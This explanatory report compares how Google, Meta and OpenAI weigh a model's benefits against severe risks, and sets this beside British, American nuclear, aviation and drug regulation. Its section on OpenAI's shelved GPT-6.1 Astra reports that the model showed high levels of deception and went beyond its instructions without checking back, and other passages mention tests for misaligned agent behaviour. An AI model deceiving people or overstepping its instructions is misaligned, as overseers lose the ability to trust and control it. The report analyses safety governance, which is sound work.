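# Making benefit weighing in AI safety frameworks explicit and auditable

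## What does weighing benefits mean in an AI safety framework, and what can outsiders check today?

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer identifies, limits and accepts severe risks from its most capable models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish one. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe" covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework's scenarios include terrorists using a model to make a known pathogen, and models breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help.

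Safeguards rarely bring such risks to zero, so each framework has to end in a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Benefit weighing means counting a model's expected benefits in that judgement. Without it, a framework would treat a model that could help design both pathogens and vaccines the same as an equally dangerous model with no medical use. Several developers let benefits count, but mostly without stating how much they count or on what evidence, so outsiders have very little to check.

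### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Companies use different terms but follow much the same sequence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes it most plainly.

Google first identifies how a model could lead to severe harm. It currently tracks weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of automated AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). In each domain it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. For example, a model reaches the biological threshold when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

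Google then tests its models with what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the real ones so that a model does not cross a real threshold between rounds of testing. If a model gets close, the company applies safeguards. Some govern use, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring traffic and closing accounts. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model privately and strip out its safeguards.

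Google then estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. For a model above one of the main thresholds, this includes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Finally, someone accepts or refuses the residual risk.

Developers can count that risk in absolute or marginal terms. Absolute risk is the full risk from a model or from the whole industry. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds, given the other models and tools people can already get. Google uses marginal risk when it assesses misuse. It reasons that its own release probably adds little if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Counting marginal risk is different from weighing benefits, but the two are easy to confuse because both make a release look better. Another problem with marginal risk is that if five companies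 each release a model that could help the same attacker, the later ones can all truthfully claim to have added little, even though the attacker now has help that nobody offered before.

The sequence usually lacks a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk the decision maker commits in advance to accepting, ideally stated as the probability of a given harm over a given time. OpenAI's "thousands of people" describes only severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal compliance in California and the EU, sets a much lower severity line, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Neither document gives the probability of such an event at which OpenAI would refuse to release a model.

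### Where benefits get in

A company does a good part of its benefit weighing before the final decision, when it decides how much protection to require.

Google recommends a security level for each of its main thresholds. For cyberattack capability, it recommends a middling level because it judges that higher ones, "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted". It reasons similarly about manipulation. It recommends exceptional security in spite of "substantial innovation costs" only for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google has therefore already traded some safety against innovation in a table before it decides about a particular model, and the record of that decision need not mention the trade-off.

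Industrial safety also lets cost limit safeguards. Its well-known ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The word "grossly" makes the rule favour safety. Google's counterpart is proportionality, which it describes as "balancing safety with innovation", but a balance favours neither side unless someone writes that preference into the framework.

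Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (the company's second version, April 2026) commits Meta to protecting model weights from theft or tampering at its highest risk level, "Critical", only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The commitment for the level below, "High", has no such qualification. This may be a drafting error, but as written, the framework allows commercial cost to limit security at the level where Meta expects the greatest danger.

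OpenAI's internal safety advisers "strive" to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which also takes the drawbacks of safeguards into account. Some of these drawbacks can be measured. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

Benefits can also be part of the risk estimate. A model that can find security holes helps people who patch software as well as people who attack it, and Meta commits to "rigorously study" the relative effect on attackers and defenders once a model passes its cyber threshold. This kind of benefit is the easiest to weigh because attacks prevented can be compared directly with attacks enabled. Faster drug discovery and higher productivity share no common unit with the risk of a pandemic.

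### Explicit and auditable

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "We released the model because its value to medical researchers outweighs the small added risk of misuse." The weighing is explicit because it is written down. With some reasons attached, it would be a risk-benefit determination, a written conclusion on whether benefits justify the identified risks (Anthropic's framework provides for one). But outsiders could not show the sentence to be false, because it gives no measure of the value, no estimate of the added risk, and no margin by which the value had to exceed the risk.

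A decision is auditable when someone outside the deciding team can check it against a stated criterion and could find it wrong. That breaks down into five requirements:

1. The developer states the criterion before it knows the result for the model in question.
2. It records the evidence on both sides, benefits as well as risks.
3. It names the person or body that decides.
4. A reviewer can read the reasons. The reviewer need not be the general public; external review, in which an organisation outside the company assesses its risk reasoning, can work under confidentiality.
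5. Some possible finding would show that the decision was wrong.

The last requirement matters most, because a company can keep excellent files and name a responsible executive and still have a criterion that no decision could violate. One example is "Risk must be acceptable" when the company decides, case by case, what acceptable means.

A decision can pass the test and still be a bad one. A developer could announce that it tolerates a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, stay within that limit, and keep complete records. The announcement would at least let outsiders see the limit and object to it.

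### Google's open-release clause

The clearest benefit clause in these documents concerns open release, which means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a misuse threshold must meet two conditions. The first, on use, is that safeguards have reduced residual risk to an acceptable level. The second, on security, is met if protection of the weights has reached the recommended level, if Google otherwise judges that protection adequate, or if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

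Google needs the last alternative because protecting weights from theft makes no sense once the company has given them away. Without some exception, it could never openly release a model above a threshold. But Google does not define which benefits count, who has to receive them, or by how much they must outweigh the risks. It lists considerations only for the risks: how well the safeguards work, how wide the deployment is, what other public models can do, and how often related misuse has happened. A reviewer with access to every internal file could therefore confirm that someone had made the assessment, but not whether it was correct.

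The exception relaxes only the condition on security. The model must still meet the condition on use, which does not weigh benefits. It is unclear how much protection this provides, since Google notes that releasing a model's weights may allow the removal of any safeguards trained into it. The exception also has no upper limit on risk. Google repeats it for the thresholds on AI research, including the one for full automation, where it warns that unrestricted access "could be catastrophic". Google seems unlikely to invoke the exception there, but nothing in the text rules it out.

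### Meta's record of benefits

Meta announced the first version of its framework in February 2025 in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which states that the framework "takes into account the benefits of the technology we're developing". The 2026 version shows how much the framework considers them.

When planning a model, Meta records the model's anticipated benefits, expected capabilities, intended uses and computing needs. The stated purpose of this record is to find comparable models, so that Meta knows what risks to expect and which tests to run, not to weigh benefits against risks. For the deployment decision, the framework mentions only the residual risk assessment. A separate section explains that benefits are hard to quantify because they emerge on different timescales from risks, the value of scientific research is hard to measure, and even a dollar figure doesn't show how much the gain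 matters to society. Meta then says it considers both benefits and risks in its decisions, but doesn't specify how or at what step.

A note in Meta's table of risk thresholds may also leave room for weighing benefits. It allows final deployment decisions to "consider additional factors beyond those covered in this Framework". The note is in the row for the lowest risk level, so it may apply only there, and the additional factors could just as well be reasons to hold a model back. Readers cannot tell where the note applies, what the factors are, or whether benefits have ever changed a Meta decision in either direction.

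Meta is much more concrete about risk. On BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information useful for biological weapons, its illustrative criterion is at least 80% refusals or safe answers in ordinary use, and at least 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. For models with certain autonomous abilities, it adds a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. Meta may revise all of these numbers, but an outsider with access to the model and the tests could check whether a release met them, which isn't possible with a standard such as "acceptable". A checkable criterion isn't necessarily strict, however. A model could meet the BioTIER criterion while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests under attack.

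### OpenAI's missing benefit term

OpenAI mentions benefits in the opening lines of both its Preparedness Framework and its Governance Framework, but not in the steps for deciding whether risk is acceptable. Under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a highly capable model. Under the Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to complement the Preparedness Framework, the company considers the scale and probability of harm in light of its safeguards.

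On paper, OpenAI does not weigh benefits at this step. But deciding whether risk has been "sufficiently" minimised requires a standard, and a company that builds models for the good they do and for revenue may well let the benefits and revenue it expects determine that standard. The documents don't establish whether OpenAI does this, so an outsider can't rule it out. Benefit weighing can be harder to detect when a framework leaves benefits out than when it includes them in a clumsily worded clause.

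In one promising provision of the Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Because these conditions are written down, later events could show the justification to be wrong.

The three companies differ more in who decides and who gets to see the reasons.

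| Developer | Who accepts the residual risk | What the framework promises to disclose | Who can object or reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | An "appropriate governance function" | Aims to inform government authorities if a model above a main threshold poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | A report for each closed or open release, with the rationale for deployment, subject to redaction | Internal governance function reviews practices; the board oversees compliance |
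| OpenAI | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Tests, results and reasoning for major deployments, subject to redaction | The board may reverse a decision |

Everyone in the last column works for the company or sits on its board. All three developers provide for outside experts, but mostly for testing and threat analysis, and largely when the company sees a need. None has an outside body decide whether the final acceptance was right.

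### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a refusal. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the model's October release because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed this the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

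The bar is hard to find. The closest wording in the Preparedness Framework is that a model should show "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". OpenAI lists this as one of several claims that could support a case for release, and gives no number or named test for it. The Governance Framework sorts loss-of-control risk into tiers, but these mostly describe models' capabilities, while Jain's complaint was about how this model tended to behave. OpenAI also calls most of those tiers exploratory.

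So outsiders know that the model fell short, but not by how much. They also cannot tell whether models OpenAI had already released would have passed the same test, or whether anyone weighed the new model's benefits. That weighing would have been interesting to see, because the benefit and the fault were closely related. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to carry out more complex tasks with less human assistance. Customers would pay for a model that keeps working without asking, but working that way can also lead it to do something nobody wanted.

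OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Constantin reported in August. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

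The refusal counts in OpenAI's favour, because giving up a planned product launch is decent evidence that a bar exists and sometimes stops a launch. But it doesn't show how high the bar is, so people who think OpenAI is too lax and people who think it is too cautious can both cite the episode, and neither group has a way to settle the matter.

### How much discretion should developers have?

Developers defend discretion mainly on the grounds that the science is immature. Google writes that because risk assessment for AI "is still developing", its judgements will often be partly subjective. Meta makes a similar argument about benefits. OpenAI's change log supports this view. OpenAI used to judge safeguards by re-running its capability tests on the safeguarded model, but in 2025 it dropped that approach as "flawed". If it had bound itself to the old method, an auditor would have spent years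 enforcing a bad test. Unforeseen situations are another reason for discretion. OpenAI was rewriting a framework only sixteen months old after an incident and a jump in capability. A published test can also become a target, which is presumably part of why Meta keeps some safety evaluations away from the teams that train its models.

The counterargument is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer collects the revenue from a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. This can distort a judgement as loose as "the benefits outweigh the risks" even if everyone is honest. For example, in its 2025 announcement Meta lists competition, economic growth and American technological leadership among the benefits of open release, but also calls open-sourcing AI "not optional". Even if all the listed benefits are real, it is hard to believe that Meta is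 seriously weighing them against the risks if it treats open release as mandatory.

Without a criterion fixed in advance, a company can also decide to ship a finished model and then pick out the benefits that make the decision look right. Companies can change their rules in the same way. Meta's first framework prescribed "Stop" for a model at the Critical level, while its second prescribes "Develop with Mitigations". Better safeguards might justify that change. Outsiders can at least debate it because Meta recorded it in a public change log, and decisions on individual models deserve a comparable record.

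The argument from immature science is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to only part of the test. It is a good reason not to fix a precise number too early, but a company can still name the decision maker and record the evidence on benefits. A company that really is unsure has more reason than most to record what it believed at the time.

A criterion can also be a set of conditions rather than a number. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk covers the case in which a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's while sharing information to support that claim. Some of these conditions require judgement, but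 they are written down in advance, and an outsider could catch OpenAI breaking at least two of them, by changing its safeguards without saying so or by letting them fall below the competitor's. Google's open-release clause has no such conditions. Adding similar ones, such as naming the expected benefits publicly before release and reporting later whether they appeared, would not require better science.

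## How do nuclear power, aviation and industrial safety set limits on acceptable risk?

Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and aircraft have long set numerical limits on how likely a disaster may be before an activity has to change or stop, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death per year or one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI developers mostly leave this threshold unspecified. In the regulated industries, an activity's benefits seldom justify exceeding the limit, and below it they count mainly through the cost of reducing the risk further.

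### Britain's three zones

The British system for limiting risk grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 its chair, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE later recounted that he thought the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation. HSE first wrote guidelines for nuclear power, and in 2001 its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended them to all industries.

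Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three zones. It treats risks in the top zone as unacceptable whatever the benefits, so the activity must become safer or stop unless there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it. Risks in the bottom zone are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually press for further reductions. In the middle zone are risks that people tolerate in return for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods and electricity. Operators must assess these risks properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and review them periodically.

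HSE expresses its boundaries for the risk of death as one person's chance of dying in a year. Its figures for actual deaths around 2000 give a sense of scale.

| Annual risk of death | What it represents |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for members of the public |
| 1 in 14,564 | Actual rate in mining and quarrying, 1999/2000 |
| 1 in 21,438 | Actual rate in construction, 1999/2000 |
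| 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary of the broadly acceptable zone |
| 1 in 1,510,000 | Actual public risk from domestic and other gas use, 1994–1999 |

Even dangerous industries were far below the workers' limit. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and it calls them guidelines to apply with common sense. HSE can still enforce safety rules when the average risk is low. The average risk from gas was already in the broadly acceptable zone, but HSE kept enforcing the rules against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants bore much more than the average risk.

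Limits on individual risk can also be too weak to guard against disasters, because a chemical works that poses a tiny risk to each of its neighbours may still be able to kill many of them at once. HSE therefore proposes a separate limit for a single major industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a cluster of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The limit is thus based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

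HSE combined a ceiling on risk with cost-benefit reasoning because it found each inadequate alone. Cost-benefit reasoning alone sets no upper limit, so a profitable enough activity could justify any risk to its neighbours. Fixed limits alone tend to be based on worst cases and can require enormous spending for little added safety.

### An ALARP calculation

The ceilings rarely constrain decisions, so most depend on ALARP. The word "grossly" in the rule comes from a 1949 British court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court held that an operator may refuse a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, established good practice settles the great majority of cases, and formal cost-benefit analysis is for high hazards and for complex or novel situations.

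Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 50 people. That is within the UK Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) limit of 1 in 5,000, so the risk is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A new shutdown system would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. The plant's figures are invented, but the method and the value of preventing a death are HSE's.

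1. The system lowers the annual chance of an explosion by 0.00004 (0.00005 minus 0.00001).
2. With 50 deaths per explosion, it averts 0.002 expected deaths a year, or 0.05 over 25 years.
3. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the safety benefit is £50,000. (The value isn't a price on anyone's life. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.)
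4. Multiplying by a disproportion factor gives the most that the operator would have to spend. A factor of 2 gives £100,000 and a factor of 10 gives £500,000.

If the system costs £300,000, the operator has to install it at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 2. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, it reports rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for workers, 2 for the public where risks are low, and 10 for the public where they are high. A full analysis would also discount future costs and benefits.

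The frequency estimate matters just as much. If the true chance of an explosion is 1 in 2,000, the plant is over the limit. If the shutdown system still removes four-fifths of the risk, its benefit rises to £500,000, and it is worth buying even without a disproportion factor. HSE asks operators to vary their assumptions like this, especially when they use the analysis to argue against a safeguard. It also doesn't accept cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP.

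The calculation counts the deaths a safeguard would avert as its benefit, and leaves out the plant's profits and the usefulness of its chemicals. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also ignores whether an operator can afford a measure. The value of the activity enters only when a safeguard slows production, because HSE counts the lost output as part of the safeguard's cost. What Google calls "costs to innovation" would belong in the same place, but HSE's method, unlike Google's, puts a figure on such costs.

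### Safety goals for American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different route. It asked how much a reactor should be allowed to add to the risks that its neighbours already face. The NRC issued a trial policy in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final version in 1986. Its two numerical objectives, which the NRC restates in a later policy paper, both use the figure of 0.1%:

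- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the goal of keeping the risk of prompt death to 0.1% of that comes to about 1 in 2 million per year. That is stricter than HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risks. The choice of 0.1% was a judgement, and many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

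To check a plant against these objectives, analysts would have to model the weather, the evacuation and the health of everyone nearby, so the NRC uses simpler stand-ins. The main one is core damage frequency, the chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A second benchmark, 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can get away.

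None of these numbers is a legal limit. The law requires what the NRC describes as "reasonable assurance" that the public is adequately protected, and no number defines adequate protection. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. To require more than that of existing plants, the agency generally has to show that the new requirement would increase safety substantially and that the increase justifies the cost. The safety goals have had the most influence on these additional requirements, and they helped shape the NRC's guidelines for analysing them.

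The American limit on nuclear risk is set without considering cost, but it isn't expressed as a number. The numerical benchmarks are goals that a plant may miss without breaking the law, so an outsider can check a plant's calculated core damage frequency against the benchmark but can't use the result alone to prove that the plant is illegal.

### Should the regulator count the value of nuclear power?

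Radiation protection includes an open assessment of benefits before anyone sets a dose limit. International principles require a practice involving radiation to produce a net benefit. In Britain, a government minister makes this decision, called justification, for new types of reactor. The developer must then meet the safety rules separately. A strong case for nuclear power can therefore get a reactor considered, but it doesn't lower the safety standard the operator must meet.

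Critics say that this arrangement makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the British government commissioned, criticises ALARP for not explicitly including wider benefits to society. It found that most ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments, with little cost-benefit analysis. In one case, regulators challenged the position of a fuel pool in a proven Japanese reactor design. One alternative discussed was a 230-metre ramp. They approved the original design only after much delay and expense.

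The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate", which would include whether a safeguard might prevent a desirable activity. The proposal had some legal support. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that Britain's highest court examined the gross disproportion test in 2011, and that one judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law.

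The UK government was more cautious about the test itself. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and says it is not reviewing the three-zone framework. But it also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in carrying out its functions. Depending on the wording, that could bring the benefits of nuclear power into decisions that used to concern only safety and the cost of safeguards. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object that the reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks. The definitions are also late. At the end of September, Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some clarifications of risk were more than 90 days overdue.

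In the United States, the NRC has proposed a bigger change. It would drop its 50-year-old version of ALARP for radiation doses, "as low as reasonably achievable". *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes a radiation health physicist who supports the change partly because people disagree about what is "reasonable". Dose limits would remain, but companies would no longer have to keep doses below those limits where they reasonably could. Without ALARP or a similar rule, a limit on risk lets companies impose any risk up to that limit.

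### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators' best-known risk limit applies to parts of an aircraft. Under US and European standards, a failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

The number comes from rough reasoning. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, allowing each one to occur once per billion hours.

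Milder failures may happen more often. On the scale that engineers commonly use, a "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope, may occur up to once in 10 million hours. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work noticeably harder, may occur up to once in 100,000 hours. An engineer who reclassifies a failure from "catastrophic" to "major" raises its permitted rate by a factor of 10,000. Designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

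The calculation doesn't include benefits, so a manufacturer can't use cheaper tickets or lower fuel consumption to justify a less reliable control system. It can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for an exemption from a rule and argue that the exemption would benefit the public, but it must also explain why the exemption would not reduce safety or how it would provide an equal level of safety.

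### What makes the numbers checkable

Nobody can directly test a claim of one failure in a billion hours, since a single aircraft would need to fly for about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, which they know from tests and long service. Analysts use a similar method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for a whole plant. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what would happen as each safety system worked or failed, and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in disaster.

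Suppose that a reactor loses power from the grid once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all power once in 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose that a flood severe enough to cut off the grid and disable both generators comes once in 1,000 years. Including the flood makes the estimated rate of total power loss about 200 times higher. Most of the skill in making these estimates lies in finding the events that make several safeguards fail together.

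HSE warns that estimates based on past accidents can mislead if the sample is too small, or so broad that it includes accidents of a different kind. It also warns that using numerical estimates alone can lead to decisions that aren't safe enough. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often misuses these targets.

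Outsiders have reason to trust such calculations only if someone can compare them with events and punish a company that gets them badly wrong. British law requires employers to report deaths, many injuries and certain near misses. Inspectors can visit sites and order dangerous work to stop, and some high-hazard activities need official consent. In its account of how it regulates, HSE reports that its prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25. Courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. Liability to victims is another incentive, but a weaker one for American reactors because US law caps what the industry must pay after an accident.

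### Reactor accidents against the predictions

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, one would expect about two accidents. There have been three major ones: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down from a shared cause.

When two accidents are expected on average, chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time, so three is not clearly worse than two. But operators have often calculated frequencies nearer 1 in 100,000 for their own plants. If that rate held across the world fleet, the expected number of accidents would be 0.2, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. The record is therefore compatible with the NRC's benchmark, but very hard to reconcile with a worldwide average of 1 in 100,000. That figure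 could still be right for a particular plant, since the fleet includes old designs, and Chernobyl's could not have obtained an American licence.

Fukushima is the more damaging case because the analysis failed in a way that can also affect good designs. The earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, much as in the example above. The plant's owner had designed for a wave of less than 6 metres, but the tsunami was about 14 metres high. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not built new defences by 2011. A risk assessment based on the design figure would have left out most of the danger.

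*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticizes risk studies for assuming that plants met their safety requirements. It compares this assumption with the violations and the design and construction errors that plants had reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Component failure rates do not reflect errors that nobody has found yet.

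### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a company can satisfy a strict numerical standard on paper. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on a reading from one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, less than two years after the model entered service.

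Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. This classification exempted MCAS from the one-in-a-billion requirement and allowed it to depend on a single sensor. The pilots in both crashes faced a confusing set of alarms, which Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered. A US House committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

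The FAA should have caught this, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, as US law allows. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful as the original safety assessment had described, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the agency had received information about the system in fragments. The FAA therefore lacked a complete picture of the system it was approving, even though it had a legal right to see everything.

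After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. Despite this estimate, it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### The case for keeping the numbers

Defenders of numerical standards can fairly reply that Boeing failed to apply the standard to the 737 MAX. If Boeing had classed the malfunction as catastrophic, the standard would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. Boeing had written down its classification and its assumption about pilots, so investigators could identify the mistake and regulators could require a redesign that compares two sensors. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired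 to defraud the FAA. Boeing could have defended its decision much more easily if the standard had required only that an aircraft be "acceptably safe".

A risk assessment can be useful even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. In 1975, a major American study of reactor risk drew attention to small leaks and operator error. The industry did not act on the findings in time, and both problems contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

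This defence is strongest for aviation, where flight recorders and public investigations expose bad assumptions fairly quickly. Airlines worldwide fly tens of millions of hours a year, so even a very rare fault has a good chance of showing up. Reactors provide far less evidence. It took three disasters over more than three decades to get a rough accident rate for the world's reactors. For risks that rare, a regulator has to judge the assumptions before anything goes wrong, and needs enough access and expertise to do so without relying on the company's account.

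## How do drug regulators and pathogen research put benefits on the record?

Drug regulators weigh benefits openly because almost every useful drug harms someone. A single ceiling on risk would either ban chemotherapy or allow dangerous headache pills. A company may sell a new drug in the United States only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective, and the FDA takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. Unlike nuclear and aviation regulators, which mostly leave benefits out of their decisions, drug regulators must weigh benefits against risks and record how they did so.

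### FDA's five rows

In 2012 Congress told FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, and specified that the framework would not change the criteria for approval. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the table that reviewers complete for each application. One column holds the evidence and its uncertainties, and the other holds the conclusions and the reasons for them, so a reader can accept the evidence and still dispute FDA's conclusions.

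The drug aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm) illustrates these rows. It is an antibody that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease, and it clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in patients' brains. FDA approved it in June 2021 and explained its reasoning in a memorandum (FDA, 2021).

In the top row, the analysis of the condition, reviewers describe how severe the disease is, whom it affects and which of its effects matter most to patients. This was easy to do for Alzheimer's. About 6.2 million older Americans had Alzheimer's dementia, and patients lived four to eight years on average after that diagnosis.

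The next row covers current treatment options. The existing Alzheimer's drugs gave modest benefits, and it was unclear whether they slowed the underlying damage to the brain. This row can decide a case, because FDA tolerates more risk and uncertainty when patients have nothing better. For example, FDA might approve a pancreatic cancer drug that killed one patient in 200, but it would not approve a hay fever drug with the same risk.

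In the benefit row, reviewers record the size of the effect, its statistical uncertainty, whether the trials measured something patients care about, and whether the trial patients resemble the people who will take the drug. For aducanumab, the main evidence came from two identically designed trials, 301 and 302. Each compared two doses with a placebo over 18 months in people with early Alzheimer's. Biogen stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In the final data from trial 302, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. The high dose did not help in trial 301.

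The risk row covers how severe, common and reversible the side effects are, and whether anything can be done about them. Brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in 41% of patients on the high dose, compared with 10% on placebo. About a quarter of those affected had symptoms, most often headaches, and serious symptoms were rare. The FDA decided that a label warning and scheduled brain scans would manage the risk.

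In the bottom row, reviewers combine the rows above into a conclusion. They use no scores or weights, and FDA calls the framework qualitative. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact in the upper rows and reach opposite conclusions.

### Europe's effects table

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) faces the same difficulty. European law tells it to refuse a drug whose balance of benefit and risk is unfavourable, but no agreed formula combines the two, as a working group of EMA noted. Its assessors instead set the main effects side by side in an "effects table", which EMA piloted in 2013. For aducanumab, EMA's *Withdrawal Assessment report* (2022) pooled the two trials. Most of its table looks like this:

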